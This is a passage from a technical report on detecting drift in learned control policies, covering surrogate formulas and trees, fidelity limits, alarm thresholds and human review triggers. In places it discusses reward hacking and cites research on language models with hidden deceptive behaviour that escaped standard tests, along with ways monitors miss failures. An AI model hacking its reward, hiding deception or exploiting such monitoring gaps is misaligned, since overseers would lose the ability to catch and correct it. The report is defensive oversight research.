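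|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 0.023 | At least 0.036 |
| 2016 | 6 | 0.017 | At least 0.035 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0.036 | At least 0.009 |
| 2018 | 6 | 0.019 | At least 0.026 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0.023 | At least 0.027 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0.025 | At least 0.052 |
| 2021 | 19 | 0.014 | At least 0.033 |
| 2022 | 16 | 0.012 | At least 0.045 |
| 2023 | 17 | 0.020 | At least 0.019 |

In seven of the nine years, the correction clearly brought the formula closer to the policy. In 2017 it may have moved the formula further from the policy. The formula lowers delta by 0.045 when the forward price equals the strike, but that year's policy was only 0.009 below the rule on average.

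The closest fit came in 2022, the year of the reward failure. Someone who treated a poor fit as the warning sign would have considered that year's policy the safest of the nine. However, the errors don't compare formulas of equal length. The corrections range from 3 to 19 symbols, and the 2022 correction is one of the longest. These lengths count only the correction, so every full formula is longer than the Black-Scholes rule it extends.

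Zernikov also tested an even simpler change to the rule, which multiplies the Black-Scholes delta by one constant chosen using the preceding year's data. The scaled delta earned significantly less reward than the policy in five of the nine years and never significantly more. This suggests that the useful part of the correction varies with the state, and that one refitted number cannot capture it.

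### Searching for the correction instead of the whole formula

Researchers in other fields also search for corrections to known formulas. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) uses symbolic regression to express a learned correction to a physics formula as an explicit equation.

Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, measured how much it helps to start a formula search from a known approximation. Two search programs first looked for a formula for factorials (such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) from scratch. For numbers from 1 to 30, their largest errors were 7.5% and 0.012%. The programs then started from Stirling's approximation and the known part of its correction, and searched only for the rest of the correction. The largest errors fell by factors of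 about 500,000 and 200,000.

Most of that accuracy comes from the part already known. Even if the missing piece is wrong by about 1%, the result still matches the factorial to within one part in a million. The total error can therefore be low even when the correction is poor, so anyone who distils a policy this way should report the correction's error relative to the correction's size.

Starting from a known formula does not guarantee a good result either. When Kunjir and colleagues let both programs search freely for a correction to a formula about chain molecules, one cut the largest error from 98% to 2.3% and the other only to 28%. This shows how much a fit can depend on the search, though it is not a fair comparison of the programs because they had different computing budgets.

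### The formulas failed when the policies did

The distilled formulas' average reward was 1.13 higher than the rule's, compared with 0.53 for the policies themselves. Smoothing probably accounts for some of this. In 2017 the smoothed policy earned 0.38 more than the original, which was nearly as much as the original's advantage over the rule. Yet smoothing changed the hedge by only about 0.006 on average over the nine years.

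But the formulas also lost reward in 2022 and had higher variance than the rule in 2023. In 2022 the formula lost 2.38 relative to the rule, while the policy it imitated lost 1.91. Zernikov tried giving the 2022 formula separate corrections for two or three ranges of m, and it still lost more than 2.1. The failure therefore came from the simple part of the policy, its tendency to short less than the rule, rather than from some complicated part of the network that a short formula would leave out.

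Two further tests point to the market as the cause. The first used a correction in the style of Hull and White, with three coefficients fitted to the preceding year and no neural network. It lost 2.30 in 2022. In the second, Zernikov froze each policy and traded it in its own test year and every later year up to 2023, which gave 45 combinations of policy and year. The policy's downside variance was lower than the rule's in 36 of them, but its ordinary variance was significantly higher in 17. A frozen policy cannot drift, and its agreement with the rule on a fixed set of states would be the same every year, so only the market could have changed its results.

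A drift monitor would have classified these policies as "moved to another simple rule", and a reviewer who read the 2016 formula could have worked out the assumption behind it. To know when that assumption would fail, the reviewer would have had to watch the link between the index and implied volatility, which is a property of the market, not of the policy.

The study's main limitation as a test of drift is that its nine policies are separate networks, not checkpoints of one training run. It cannot show whether a policy came close to Black-Scholes early in training, or whether the gap opened gradually or all at once. Zernikov has published the code, so someone could check both by saving checkpoints during a single run.

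## What a high fidelity score does and does not guarantee

A high fidelity score shows that a short surrogate formula closely matches a hedging policy in the states tested. A reviewer who has read the formula understands the policy only if the match also holds in untested states, the formula's actions depend on the same inputs as the policy's, and the formula leaves out nothing important. The score alone does not establish any of these conditions.

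### States outside the test set

Suppose a thermostat's records cover only room temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees, and a rule with a single threshold matches the policy's action in all of them. The rule's fidelity is 100% whether the policy would heat at 5 degrees or switch off, because the records contain no temperatures that low.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a simplified model's match to the original extends beyond familiar data. They used small language models rather than control policies. The models read strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting, and predicted which kind would close next. After training, the models were almost always right, even on bracket patterns not in the training data, but their accuracy was about 75% on strings with deeper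 nesting than any in training.

The researchers then simplified each model's attention, the part that determines which earlier brackets affect a prediction. One method compressed the numbers that attention compares, keeping only the combinations that varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four combinations, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns the two models often disagreed, although the original was still almost always right. Judging the original by the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well it generalised.

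The simplified model did worse than the original on harder strings, probably because it kept only coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough only for familiar strings. Another simplification made each prediction depend on the single most relevant earlier bracket. It matched the original on new patterns but erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original.

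Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when they simplified a part of one model that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than the training examples.

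The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The simplified versions were still neural networks, so the figures do not show how much fidelity a decision tree would lose. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap in some cases.

A tree that closely matches an agent can match it less well after a small change in conditions. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted trees to agents that played 13 Atari games. They used episodes that began with 0 to 24 steps of doing nothing, then tested the trees further on episodes that began with 25 to 29. Agreement between tree and agent rose or stayed within a percentage point in 11 games, but fell from 88% to 68% in Demon Attack and from 74% to 58% in Boxing. The change in conditions was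 very mild, so trees that pass such a test could still fail under a larger change.

Familiar data can sometimes be used to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify bracket strings. The models followed different rules on unfamiliar strings, and their attention patterns on familiar strings usually revealed which rule each would follow, even when those patterns were not directly responsible for the answer. However, these predictions came from looking inside the models, and a surrogate fitted only to a policy's actions contains no information about the policy's internals.

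*Position* recommends testing an explanation by deliberately changing the conditions so that the proposed mechanism still works but any shortcut that could have produced the same behaviour fails.

### The same actions from different inputs

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained policies that receive a list of the objects on the screen and relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. They then used VIPER to distil each policy into a decision tree.

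The Pong tree chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was also a more reliable input, because the ball flickers on the screen.

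To test this interpretation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The policies' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary networks that learned from the screen image. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, had not revealed this problem because they marked the ball and both paddles. A new policy trained without the opponent in its inputs could play the game whether or not the opponent was visible.

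*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests a different change, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The table gives typical scores for six training methods. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first player to reach 21 points wins.

| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
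|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

People who had practised on the ordinary game scored higher after the change, so greater difficulty does not explain the agents' losses. IMPALA's small loss suggests that training on Pong does not always produce a strong dependence on the opponent.

A fidelity score alone would probably not have exposed the shortcut. Suppose following the ball and following the opponent's paddle give different moves in only 2% of ordinary states. If the policy always follows the paddle, a tree that uses only the ball still has 98% fidelity, and a reviewer would conclude that the policy follows the ball. Same-form fidelity has this weakness whenever the starting rule uses the ball.

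Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because they read the tree and because the opponent's paddle was among its inputs. A designer could easily have left that input out as irrelevant. Even with both the ball and the paddle as inputs, CART could have picked the ball, since the two separate the actions almost equally well. Testing the policy in states where the two explanations predict different moves, such as when the opponent stands still, would distinguish them, but it is hard to know in advance which input to alter.

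Sieusahai and Guzdial looked for surrogates that give the right answer for the wrong reason. They identified the objects that mattered most to the surrogate's prediction and replaced those objects' positions and other features with values from other states. They kept the altered state that most changed the surrogate's prediction, then checked whether the agent's action changed too. It did in 92.8% of cases in Pong and in 72% on average across the 13 games. This suggests the agents relied on at least some of the same objects. But the researchers don't report how often altering other objects would have changed the action, and replacing several objects at once doesn't show which one mattered.

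Their results also roughly indicate whether high fidelity goes with shared inputs. In Asterix, the tree matched the agent in 95.7% of states, but the agent's action changed in only 40.6% of the altered ones. In Boxing, the figures were 74.1% and 86.0%. Across all 13 games, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.08 (calculated here from the published tables). This evidence is weak because the games differ in their objects and actions, but it gives no reason to treat fidelity as a substitute for altering the inputs.

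### Mechanisms missing from the surrogate

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also reaches those outputs by the same internal steps. All the fidelity measures used so far are behavioural.

Two networks can compute the same output in different ways, so a proxy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or miss some that it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls this the *proxy fidelity problem*. It focuses mainly on proxies that reconstruct a network's internal activity from simpler parts that people can interpret.

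Barez and colleagues give the example of a search for "deception circuits", meaning connected parts of a network that produce deceptive behaviour. If researchers find none in the proxy, the original network could still contain one. They also cite language models whose hidden deceptive behaviour escaped standard tests but was detectable in the models' internal activity.

A distilled tree can miss a mechanism because the mechanism is rarely active. Suppose a thermostat policy shuts down in response to a sensor fault that affects one state in 10,000. A tree that lacks this response but otherwise matches the policy has a fidelity of 99.99%. A test set of 20,000 independent states would contain two such faults on average and would have a 14% chance of containing none.

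A surrogate with a perfect score can still differ from the policy in rare cases. If it matches the policy in all of n independent test states, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of disagreement is about 3/n. For 20,000 states, that is 0.015%. A thermostat that acts once a minute makes about 525,600 decisions a year, so this limit allows about 79 disagreements a year, all of which could occur during faults.

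The review suggests two approaches. One is the *interchange intervention*, which tests whether a part of the surrogate corresponds to a part of the network. Suppose a surrogate first checks whether electricity is cheap and then chooses an action. The test on the policy network would work as follows.

1. Run the network in one state where electricity is cheap and in another where it is expensive.
2. Find the internal activity that seems to represent the price.
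3. Copy that activity from the cheap state into the run for the expensive state.
4. Check whether the action changes as it does when someone makes the same swap in the surrogate.

Interchange tests are harder to run on an ordinary distilled tree than on a proxy built from the network's internal activity, because someone first has to find what in the network corresponds to each branching condition in the tree. Barez and colleagues propose training proxies to pass these tests, but a score used as a training target is no longer independent evidence.

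The other suggestion is a theorem that bounds how much the internal calculations of a proxy and its network can differ, given how accurately the proxy reconstructs the network. Agreement on actions alone could not give such a bound, since two policies can choose the same action in every state and still calculate it differently.

### Matching the policy and performing well

A surrogate can also mislead by being too good at the task. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies to agents a problem that Zhou described in 2004, the *fidelity-accuracy dilemma*. For a task with correct answers, the two goals are

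fidelity = 1 − average difference between surrogate and network

accuracy = 1 − average difference between surrogate and correct answer

Wherever the network is wrong, the surrogate can match the network or give the correct answer, but not both.

Suppose a network is right in 80% of states and a tree distilled from it is right in 90%. The two must disagree in at least 10% of states, so fidelity cannot exceed 90%. The network is wrong in 20% of states and the tree in 10%, so the tree can reproduce at most half of the network's mistakes. Someone who reads the tree to learn where the network fails will miss at least half of those mistakes.

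Whether a tree should aim for performance or fidelity depends on what will control the system. If the tree will replace the network, only performance matters. If the network will stay in control, the tree should reproduce the network's faults, and Bewley calls a tree that generalises better "an actively bad result". The hedging formulas that earned more reward than the policies they imitated therefore make those policies look slightly better than they are. Bewley and Zhou both reject a compromise between the two goals. In drift monitoring the network stays in control, so fidelity is the right goal.

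Fidelity is harder to interpret for control policies, because there is usually no single correct action and performance means return, which can change independently of fidelity. Bewley cites an earlier study of driving policies in which medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest trees, although the largest predicted more than 99.9% of the policies' actions correctly on new data. In another study, researchers fitted trees to a network that played a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and increasing the depth from 6 to 7 did not help.

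Bewley also questions whether a proof about a tree applies to the network that the tree imitates. VIPER fits the tree partly to states that the tree reaches when it is in control. If the network visits different states, a property proved for the tree may not hold for the network.

### What an imperfect surrogate can still do

Surrogates can still be useful despite these objections. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone system, safety figures calculated from the trees closely matched those measured on the networks. But this is only one system, and the researchers knew the figures matched because they also ran the networks.

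Surrogates can also be useful with much lower fidelity. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate to find situations where a trained policy fails. Their surrogate is a neural network rather than a readable rule. It learns from the policy's training records to predict both the policy's actions and what happens next. Given a starting situation, such as a car's position in a car park, it simulates several episodes and estimates how likely the policy is to fail.

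Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid robot upright and driving from camera images. For each task, they used the method to choose 50 situations likely to cause failures, then ran the real policy in all of them. The table shows how much of the variation in the policy's actions the surrogate explained, and the average number of new failures each method found. The failure counts combine ten surrogates and use the best search method for each.

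| Task | Variation in actions explained | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 82% | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 79% | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 64% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid. The advantage over the best other surrogate was statistically significant in parking and driving but not with the humanoid.

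The surrogate could be this inaccurate because it only had to rank the situations roughly by risk. In the driving task, its simulated car sometimes continued past the point where the real one crashed, so the surrogate underestimated the chances of failure. If the true chances in three situations are 90%, 50% and 10%, and the surrogate estimates 30%, 20% and 5%, the estimates are too low but the order is still correct.

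Running the real policy in the situations the surrogate flags also exposes false alarms, and each check takes one simulation. This misses failures that the surrogate ranks too low, because nobody runs those situations. A confirmed failure is therefore solid evidence about the policy, but a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe.

The ranking of situations by score can also become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In parking, a situation that led to failure scored higher than one that did not about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 63% for parking spaces absent from the training data, but was still 81% for unfamiliar starting positions.

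Xu and colleagues also found that surrogates can go out of date as a policy changes. The training records came from earlier versions of each policy, and when the researchers reran recorded situations with the final version, 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed. A surrogate fitted to one checkpoint therefore needs to be tested again before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about a later one.

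## Setting an alarm and investigating when it sounds

Someone has to decide how large a fall in agreement or fidelity should trigger a review, and what to do if the review finds a problem. A record of earlier training runs makes it much easier to set the threshold.

### Thresholds from past runs

Suppose a team has kept one checkpoint from each of 40 past runs, and later use showed that 10 were bad and 30 were good. The team calculates how far each checkpoint's rule agreement had dropped since step zero. The table compares three thresholds for this drop, using invented figures. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 new checkpoints, of which 20 are bad.

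| Alarm at a fall of | Bad ones caught | Good ones flagged | Missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0 | 490 |
| 10 points | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 4 | 98 |
| 20 points | 5 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 10 | 33 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the 10-point threshold is best, because its 4 misses and 98 false alarms are together as bad as 4 × 20 + 98 = 178 false alarms. The 20-point threshold is best if a miss is only as bad as 5 false alarms, and the 5-point threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 200.

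This calculation has to use the share of future checkpoints expected to be bad. A quarter of the archived checkpoints are bad, perhaps because people tend to keep memorable failures. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, adding up the misses and false alarms in the archive would favour the 5-point threshold, which would flag about half of all good checkpoints.

The rates are also uncertain. Catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%, and flagging 3 of 30 is compatible with a rate from 2% to 27%. A threshold chosen because it did best on these runs will probably do worse on new ones, so it is worth setting some runs aside to test it. The thresholds behind the F-1 scores of Pan and colleagues' detectors were also chosen in hindsight, and would probably do worse on new runs too.

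To judge whether an alarm comes early enough, the team also needs to know when each failure began. For *FailureSpot* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, researchers went through each recording frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong.

### When there are no past failures

A team with no record of failures may still have some successful runs. *Conformal prediction* is a way of setting a threshold from these alone. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it for a detector that scores how unusual a surgical robot's movements look on camera. They took the highest score from each of N successful runs and sorted these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak in position

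⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a successful run, and the brackets mean rounding up.

For drift, each peak would be the largest fall in agreement during a successful training run. With 19 such runs and α at 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest peak. If the next successful run resembles the earlier ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the top two and exceeding the threshold. The lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee with N successful runs is 1/(N + 1), which is 25% for three runs.

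*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that this kind of calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any failures. The limit on false alarms also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. In the example with 19 runs, the actual false-alarm rate would be between about 2% and 23% for nine sets in ten.

Useful training normally moves a policy further from its rule over time, so a single threshold may be too lenient early in training or too strict later. *FailureSpot* varies the threshold during a run, following the usual pattern in successful runs. The same approach would compare a checkpoint at 100,000 steps with good runs at about that stage. Calibration also assumes that conditions stay the same. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered examples can make robot failure detectors more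 reliable when conditions change.

A team can estimate how many failures a threshold would catch by causing some on purpose. Huang and colleagues tested with 320 failures, 90 of which occurred naturally. They induced the other 230, for example by freezing the camera or distorting the robot's commands. With the camera on the robot's wrist, their main detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four training seeds, it averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. A team monitoring drift could train a few policies on rewards with known faults, such as those from Pan and colleagues' study. Artificial failures may be easier to catch than natural ones, however.

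A team that doesn't even have successful runs can start by reviewing the checkpoints that have moved furthest and a few chosen at random. The results become its first archive.

### Why most alarms may be false

The 10-point threshold catches 80% of bad checkpoints and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 20 of 1,000 checkpoints are bad, it gives 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of alarms are true. The alarm is still useful, because reviewing 114 checkpoints at random would turn up only about two bad ones.

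Suppose a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's.

| The alarm sounds when | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags a checkpoint | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both checks flag it | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Either check flags it | 19.2 | 186.2 | 9% |

Requiring both checks to trigger makes an alarm four times as likely to be real, but the share of bad checkpoints caught falls from 80% to 64%. Requiring only one of them to trigger catches almost every bad checkpoint but produces more alarms to investigate.

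Two measures of distance from the same rule are rarely independent, because a useful improvement can look distant on both. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 98 good checkpoints that the first had flagged, 49 false alarms would remain and only 21% of alarms would be real. A second check that uses different information is better, such as the undelivered cooling that exposed errors in Zhao and colleagues' simulations.

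When failures are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate greatly change the share of alarms that are real. If 2% of runs failed, 44% of the alarms from Huang and colleagues' main detector would be real, but the share would be only 29% at the average rates over four seeds.

### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

Researchers have tested disagreement as a trigger for human review in other settings. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) paired a primary system with a second one that had learned the same task separately. When the two disagreed by more than a set amount, a person would decide.

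In the researchers' first test, the networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 named the objects in 50,000 photographs. Their first choices differed for 23.3% of the photographs, and the researchers assumed that a person would label all of these correctly. The table gives the remaining errors. A top-5 error means that the right answer was not among the system's five best guesses.

| Method | First choice wrong | Top-5 error |
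|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| A person checks the same number of photographs, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| A person checks the photographs where the networks disagree | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Flagging the photographs on which the two networks' first choices differed caught 65% of the top-5 errors, compared with about 23% expected from a random selection of the same size. It missed the other 35% because both networks made the same wrong first choice. Only 22% of the flagged photographs had a top-5 error.

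The second test compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a neural network trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. The researchers added up the difference between the two steering angles over one second and set a threshold equivalent to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees. They tested whether exceeding that threshold predicted a *disengagement* (the driver or the car ending automatic steering) within the next five seconds. The prediction was right 90.4% of the time.

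That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of periods near disengagements and away from them. The data contained 6,500 disengagements, and the six-second periods around them made up about 2.6% of driving time. If the false-alarm and miss rates were both 9.6%, about 20% of alarms in ordinary driving would fall near a disengagement.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) applied the idea to language models by measuring how improbable the first model's answer was under a second model. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model can help particularly when the first is wrong but confident. On some trivia questions, however, the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

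A starting rule is probably a weaker second opinion than the second model in these systems. In the examples that Gorbett and Jana highlight, that model was always more accurate than the first, whereas a policy is usually trained to outperform its rule. A policy that began as a copy of the rule may also have kept some of its mistakes, and the two will not disagree about those.

A large disagreement may also say little about the outcome. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of an AI system's assessment a person should check. They used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, and the researchers tried to predict the reviewers' average overall score after replacing or supplementing a few of the AI scores with human ones. In a simple linear model, the value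 of asking a person about one aspect is

(relevance to the outcome)² × (variation in the human score that the AI scores do not predict)

This formula does not use the average gap between the AI and human scores. Suppose the AI always scores originality 0.2 too high. The gap is large, but subtracting 0.2 removes it, so there is no need to ask a person. If the AI instead gives every paper 0.5 while human scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the average gap is only 0.1, but the AI scores don't show which papers are more original.

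Choosing two aspects by the largest predicted disagreement was about as bad as choosing them at random, with errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing them by the formula. For comparison, with one of the AI models the error was about 0.70 using AI scores alone and 0.48 using all ten human scores. Another language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, and peer review is very different from control.

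Still, the same reasoning applies to policies. If a hedging policy always shorts 0.05 less than Black-Scholes, a reviewer needs to assess that difference only once. A policy that departs slightly and irregularly from its starting rule on freezing nights may deserve more attention.

The formula never selected ethics for human review, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects and fully review a random sample of cases. For a drift monitor, this would mean always examining rare but dangerous states and regularly reviewing a random sample of checkpoints that raised no alarm. The random reviews are needed to estimate how many failures the alarm misses.

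### Combining unfamiliar situations with uncertain actions

Detectors that monitor a robot while it works could provide a second check. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER detects unfamiliar observations with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs then match on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones.

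To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many short sequences of actions from the policy for the same observation and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. The entropy is low if the sequences fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. FIPER adds up each signal over a short period so a single odd moment does not cause an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, setting the alarm thresholds from 50 successful runs in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. They scored each detector by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. FIPER scored 78%, and four earlier detectors scored between 61% and 69%. But on three of the tasks, at least one earlier detector did as well as FIPER or better. Most of FIPER's lead came from the task of folding a rope into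 a pretzel shape, where it scored 85% and the best earlier detector scored 67%.

The next table shows the effect of requiring both signals. Only the *band* threshold comes with a guarantee about false alarms; the *simple* threshold sets a separate limit at each moment. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that 2% of runs fail.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Share of alarms that are real |
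|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Simple | 91% | 35% | 5% |
| Either signal is high | Simple | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Both signals are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 8% |
| Either signal is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 2% |

Requiring both signals helps a great deal, but most alarms would still be false if failures were this rare. Even with the band, the false alarm rate was above the researchers' target of 1% to 10%, probably because some of the successful test runs were under changed conditions, such as different block sizes, which the guarantee does not cover. Huang and colleagues' detector has much lower error rates, but it was tested on different tasks and failures, so we can't tell from these rates which method is better.

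Both detectors monitor a finished policy, not one in training. Running FIPER on each checkpoint could show whether the policy has begun to visit unfamiliar states. FIPER's uncertainty signal would be less useful for detecting reward hacking, because a policy that has learned to block the ramp may do so with little uncertainty. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state has no such signal.

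### Finding where the policy and the rule disagree

When an alarm sounds, the first step is to rule out measurement error by refitting the surrogate and repeating the control distillation. If the fall is real, the next step is to find where the policy has changed.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a way to collect states for comparing two policies. The first policy runs until it reaches a state where the second would act differently. Both then continue separately from that state for a fixed number of steps before the first policy takes over again. Running this procedure once with the trained policy first and once with the starting rule first covers the states each one visits.

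A small decision tree can then summarise where the disagreements occur. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called DeltaXplainer, which labels each example by whether two models disagree, fits a tree to those labels, and turns every branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule. For the thermostat that now heats below 20.5 degrees instead of 19, the tree would need only one rule, which is that the old and new policies disagree between 19 and 20.5 degrees.

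The researchers tested this on classifiers rather than policies. They trained one model on a dataset and another on the same dataset plus further examples they had altered. The table gives the results for electricity-price data, when each rule had to cover at least 1% of the training examples.

| Alteration | Rules | Flagged examples that really differ | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large shift in some inputs | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |
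| Shuffled values | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Slight random noise | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |

The tree worked well when the disagreements were concentrated in a few regions and poorly when they were small and scattered. Overall accuracy would not have shown this, because the two models agreed almost everywhere. With slight noise, the tree was right on 95% of examples but found only a quarter of the disagreements. An investigator should therefore check what share of the disagreements the tree finds before relying on its rules.

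### Describing the new policy as exceptions

A reviewer needs to know where the trained policy and the original rule disagree, what the policy now does there, and what follows from it. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a new policy as a list of exceptions to the old one. A state counts as an exception only if the two policies act differently there and the difference is likely to change what happens next. This leaves out harmless disagreements like those of the robot in the lift.

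Their method groups these states into regions and lists the regions in the order the new policy reaches them. It then reports whether each outcome users care about improves, worsens or remains uncertain. In one example, an agent crosses a map by going north instead of east in one region, then east instead of south in two others. It collects more reward this way but spends less time in the area where its users want it to stay. Yao and colleagues tested the method only on this map and on a task with 11 states.

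For the thermostat whose threshold varies with the price and the hour, the method might give three exceptions to "heat below 19 degrees". If temperatures are spread evenly, as before, these exceptions account for all of the 20% disagreement.

| Time | Room temperature | Rule | Policy | Share of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to noon | 19 to 20.5 | Off | Heat | 7.5% |
| Noon to six | 19 to 22.5 | Off | Heat | 8.75% |
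| Six to midnight | 17.5 to 19 | Heat | Off | 3.75% |

### Forcing the rule's action

To find out whether an exception to the starting rule helps, one can make the policy follow the rule where the exception applies, leave it alone elsewhere, and compare its results with those of the unmodified policy over many episodes. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) tested policies in a similar way in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. Their method, LEGIBLE, takes its rules from the policy's behaviour instead of from a starting rule. If a Pac-Man policy has learned not to walk north into a wall, LEGIBLE extends this rule to the other three directions. It then makes the policy follow the extended rules and checks whether the return rises. A rise means the policy had not generalised what it learned to other situations.

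In six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, between 5% and 16% of the extended sets of rules raised the return significantly. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since the significance level was 5%. Randomly generated rules revealed fewer weaknesses in eight of the eleven levels and tasks but more in the other three.

The useful rules had a clearer effect when combined. On a small Pac-Man level, they raised the average return from 1,024 to 1,269, while doubling the training time instead gave 1,018. In a roundabout driving task, they raised it from 361 to 777, compared with 499 from longer training. At an intersection, they raised it only from 11.5 to 12.7.

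The training reward alone cannot show whether drift is a problem, because forcing a reward-hacking policy to follow the original rule would lower that reward. The test therefore needs a measure of the outcome the designers want.

| Effect of forcing the rule on the training reward | Effect on the true outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Gets worse | The exception is an improvement |
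| Falls | Gets better | The policy is hacking its reward |
| Rises | Gets better | Training has made a mistake |
| Rises | Gets worse | The exception helps in a way the reward does not measure |
| No change | No change | The exception makes little difference |

Exceptions can also depend on one another. The thermostat stores heat in the afternoon so it can use less in the evening. Forcing the rule only in the afternoon might leave the house cold later, and forcing it only in the evening might waste the stored heat. Either test could make the remaining exception look bad even if the two work well in combination, so related exceptions should be tested together as well as separately.

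### Whether reviewers should see exceptions or the whole policy

A list of exceptions is usually shorter than a full description, but people may not find it easier to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked participants to predict how an agent would move through a maze. They first memorised a simple rule: go up in the lower half, go down in the upper half and stay put if blocked. They then used two kinds of decision tree. One gave all of the agent's actions, and the other gave only those that departed from the rule.

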